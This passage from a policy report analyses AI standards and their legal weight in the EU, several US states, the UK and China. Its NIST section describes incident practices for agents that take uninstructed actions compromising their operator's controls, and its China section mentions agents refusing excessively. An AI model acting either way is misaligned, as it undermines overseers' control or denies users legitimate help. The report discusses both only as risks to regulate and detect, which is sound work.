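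The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to ban company experts, but it doesn't explain why they can't be named. IEEE SA requires participants to disclose their employers and sponsors and still attracts experts from industry.

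CEN and CENELEC explained in an annex to the Commission's reply that their rules keep working documents inside the participating organisations, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry through a national member. They said they had gone beyond their usual practice for AI, with a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that has about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent. This may encourage frank discussion, but it prevents outsiders from seeing which company asked for a requirement to be softened.

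Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. The decision clears only the Commission, because the private standards bodies' procedures were outside her mandate.

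### Who may read them

In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. Euronews (2024) reported that the court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure and overturned both the Commission's refusal and a lower court's 2021 ruling. The standards form part of EU law, so people must be able to find out what they require.

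The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling now applies to EN 18286 but not to the drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission argued that it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which depend partly on selling standards.

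The distinction makes legal sense because a draft is not binding, but it gives the public free access only after the main chance to change the text has passed. The German enquiry on the risk management draft ran for two months, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listed copies from €173.40. A large provider could easily afford that, but a patients' group commenting on six drafts at a similar price would need more than €1,000, unless its national body let it read them online for free.

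### The Commission's proposal for faster standards

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would change several of these rules. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may write common specifications, and let unfinished deliverables support conformity while work on the full standard continues. It would also strengthen standards bodies' duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and create free repositories for standards developed under EU law. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

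The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. This would help less with AI standards, because EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the first request to reach the Official Journal. Even so, it arrived after the high-risk duties had originally been due to start.

Other parts of the proposal could help more. They would allow greater use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. A test method from IEEE SA or MLCommons might then enter EU compliance work sooner than a new European standard could. This would also revive and intensify the argument about industry influence, because some of those organisations let companies vote directly, and a coalition's members may include the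 providers whose systems the test would assess.

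## Legal weight outside the EU

Outside the EU, governments use several alternatives to the presumption of conformity. Some laws let a company use a standard in its defence or require it to disclose which standards it follows, while others make the standard compulsory. Governments can also leave standards voluntary and encourage independent assessors to use them.

| Place | Role of standards | Status in December 2026 |
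|---|---|---|
| Texas | Following a recognised framework can support a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | None in the new law, which replaces one that relied on them | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| California | Large developers must describe how they incorporate standards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China | Some national standards are compulsory, others recommended | Labelling standard compulsory since September 2025 |
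| UK | Voluntary, with support for independent assessors | Policy paper from a previous government |

### A defence in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature, 2025) bans a few uses of AI, and most of the bans depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop a system intending to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, but unequal results alone don't prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty for a violation that the company can't cure is between $80,000 and $200,000. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

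The defence relies on technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that doesn't regulate AI. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, and a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Under the Texas law, a defendant isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of the Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework.

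Under this clause, following the Profile does not protect a company that never discovers the violation, while a company that finds the violation through its own testing is protected even if it follows no framework. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the clause too broadly as a safe harbour for "substantial compliance".

"Substantially complies" will also be hard to apply, because the Profile contains only suggested actions, not requirements. The triage supplier would need a different framework anyway, since its model isn't generative. ISO/IEC 42001 is a plausible candidate, but the law doesn't name it, and a court would have to accept a management system standard as a risk management framework.

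The defence fits awkwardly with bans that depend on intent, because a company that meant to discriminate would probably not need an internal review to discover it. The defence is more useful to a company whose employee broke the law without its knowledge. It doesn't require the company to fix what it found, although a separate provision prevents the attorney general from suing a company that cures the violation within 60 days of being notified.

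The law requires no new assessment when a system changes. If retraining made the triage model miss more patients from one ethnic group, the ban on discrimination wouldn't apply, because nobody would have intended the result. The bank's fraud detector is even less exposed to the ban, because a federally insured bank that complies with banking law is treated as complying with it.

The attorney general's power to investigate may matter more for systems that learn. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and a description of how it monitors the system after release. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expect this power to bring many private companies under regulatory review, even though the law bans only a few intentional harms.

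### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 AI law relied much more heavily on standards. It called for risk management programmes aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to LawFuel, and it offered affirmative defences, which let a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the duties were due to start. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

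The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence based on standards. It also drops the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

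The new law regulates changes to tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers must notify the companies that use these tools of "material updates". These include new model parameters if the developer should know that they are likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance. Developers must also keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. Someone turned down for a loan can ask which version was used to assess them.

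Suppose a developer retrains a loan-scoring tool every week, and one retraining lowers the approval rate from 40% to 35%. The developer would almost certainly have to tell the lenders, but it wouldn't have to test the new version before releasing it, and it could notify them a "reasonable time" after the release. It might not have to report a series of smaller cuts if it considered each one immaterial.

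The law would cover neither the fraud detector nor, in most cases, the triage model. It exempts fraud prevention, medical devices overseen by the FDA, and most uses of AI by healthcare providers that are subject to federal health privacy law.

### Does a safe harbour reward paperwork?

Critics object that a safe harbour tied to a process standard lets a company use its documents to avoid a penalty, even if its system is bad. This problem is worse for self-learning systems, because the model can deteriorate while the documents stay in order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique of California's law, proposes letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

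Defenders can reply that many companies would otherwise have no controls. A company that starts a risk programme to gain a legal defence still ends up with a list of risks, people responsible for them and records that an investigator can demand. It may also find problems earlier. Greenberg Traurig cites the safe harbour and suggests that companies consider aligning their AI programmes with frameworks such as NIST's. The law is therefore influencing legal advice, though that doesn't show how many companies follow the advice.

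In Texas the incentive is probably weak. If a risk programme cost $50,000 a year and removed all risk of one maximum penalty of $200,000, avoiding the penalty would justify the cost only if the company expected at least a one-in-four chance of it each year. Most companies would put the chance far lower, because most bans require intent and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. A defence and the objection about paperwork would both matter much more under a law with a broad duty of care, such as Colorado's original one.

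Legislators could answer much of that objection by linking the defence to the version in use. The triage supplier might qualify only if the version that assessed the patient had passed its release test. The supplier would then have a reason to test every version, whereas if the defence depended only on its procedures, it could still qualify after testing one version in four.

One precedent is a 2018 Ohio law that gives companies sued over data breaches a defence if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Comparing breaches at similar companies in Ohio and neighbouring states, before and after the law, would give better evidence than either side's argument.

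### California's duty to disclose

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

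A developer could arguably meet this duty by explaining that it follows no standard. But the law also requires the developer to follow its own framework, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. A voluntary standard can therefore bind a developer that promises in its framework to follow it.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on a separate page about its voluntary commitments. If a developer promised in its California framework to keep such a certificate and then let it lapse, the attorney general could seek a penalty. That risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises about standards few and vague.

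A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" model. Each developer sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial and must explain them in its framework. The public can at least read and criticise these criteria, but they could leave the same gaps as the EU's Code of Practice does for small weekly updates and for agents that learn by saving notes.

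Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement could cover a model that helps train its successor before either is on sale.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. The score depends on the choice of principles, but the question is fair, since a developer can disclose a weak safety plan and still comply. Anthropic, which must follow such laws, argues for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as best practice develops.

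Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The bill would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Twice-yearly audits would go well beyond disclosure, but a model updated every week would still change many times between them.

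### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three strands: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. By October NIST was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently for the same centre, and it now calls advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI) in its documents.

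Several documents followed in the autumn, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. Because this check follows an incident, it wouldn't apply to an agent that had learned something harmful but not yet acted on it.

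NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, after a workshop in May with more than 400 participants (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A blog series covers how to establish an agent's identity and permissions, and its second instalment is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Identity checks can help an investigator trace a payment to a particular agent but, like signatures on model files, they don't show how the agent behaves.

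In November, NIST requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. An uplift result could go out of date quickly for an agent that writes its own tools, because each new tool may help its users do more. Another draft, which NIST (2026) opened for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents. NIST intends the draft's terms to inform other standards.

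NIST has no vote in SC 42. ANSI represents the United States there, so NIST's experts have to work through the US mirror committee. NIST has one more direct method. In a pilot begun in 2025, it writes a "zero draft" with public input and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. Even if SC 42 took up one of the November drafts immediately, it usually takes three years to produce a standard, so publication would come in late 2029.

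NIST's documents can gain force in the United States much sooner. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advises financial institutions to take part early, before agent standards influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. California's law also allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that opts in then complies with the state's reporting rules by meeting the guidance, and breaks state law if it fails to meet it. If the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA qualified and the office designated it, its reporting practices would bind any developer that opted in.

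### Britain's market for assurance

The UK government tried to encourage independent assessment without making it compulsory. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

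Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of this market. To help them, the government planned an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to lay the foundations for an AI assurance profession. A professional qualification certifies the assessor's skill and stays valid however much the assessed system changes, so reassessment would again depend on the hospital's contract.

The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its plans don't necessarily bind the present one, but British work on standards has continued. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the UK committee that mirrors SC 42 and the European committee JTC 21, lists 110 projects in progress. It also shows that BSI withdrew the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, probably because the European edition replaced it. As a member of CEN, BSI must adopt EN 18286, the quality management standard for the EU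 AI Act, but following it gives no presumption of conformity under British law.

### China's compulsory and recommended standards

Chinese law divides national standards into mandatory ones, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. GB 45438-2025 is mandatory and has applied since 1 September 2025. It specifies how to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with both visible labels and hidden data in the file, but a correct label is not evidence that the system is safe. The duty applies to every output, so retraining the system does not change it.

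GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, is only recommended, but it carries more weight than that status suggests. Many public services must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and a recognised standard is the obvious basis for that assessment. It grew out of TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that set pass marks. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. A service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The 5% limit would detect the excessive refusals that Zhao and colleagues found in some agents.

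These numbers make it easier to compare providers than most ISO/IEC documents do, but chance can still affect whether a service passes. A service with a true rate of 89% would pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six. Many of the listed risks concern political and social content, so a high score is weak evidence that a medical model is accurate. TC260-003 also calls for providers to repeat the assessment themselves after "important" updates, but it is unclear whether a weekly retraining counts as important.

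### Trade rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires member countries to base compulsory technical rules for products on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. A rule that follows the standard and serves a recognised aim such as safety is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily, unless a challenger shows otherwise. Peru used these provisions to win a case in 2002 against a European rule on which tinned fish could be sold as sardines. AI rules based on ISO/IEC standards would therefore be easier to defend than rules a country invented itself. But the agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a scanner with built-in AI than to the same software sold as an online service. SC 42's standards also mostly leave out pass marks and fixed rules on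 retesting, so a country could require the triage model to reach 92% sensitivity, or to pass a new test after every retraining, without contradicting them.
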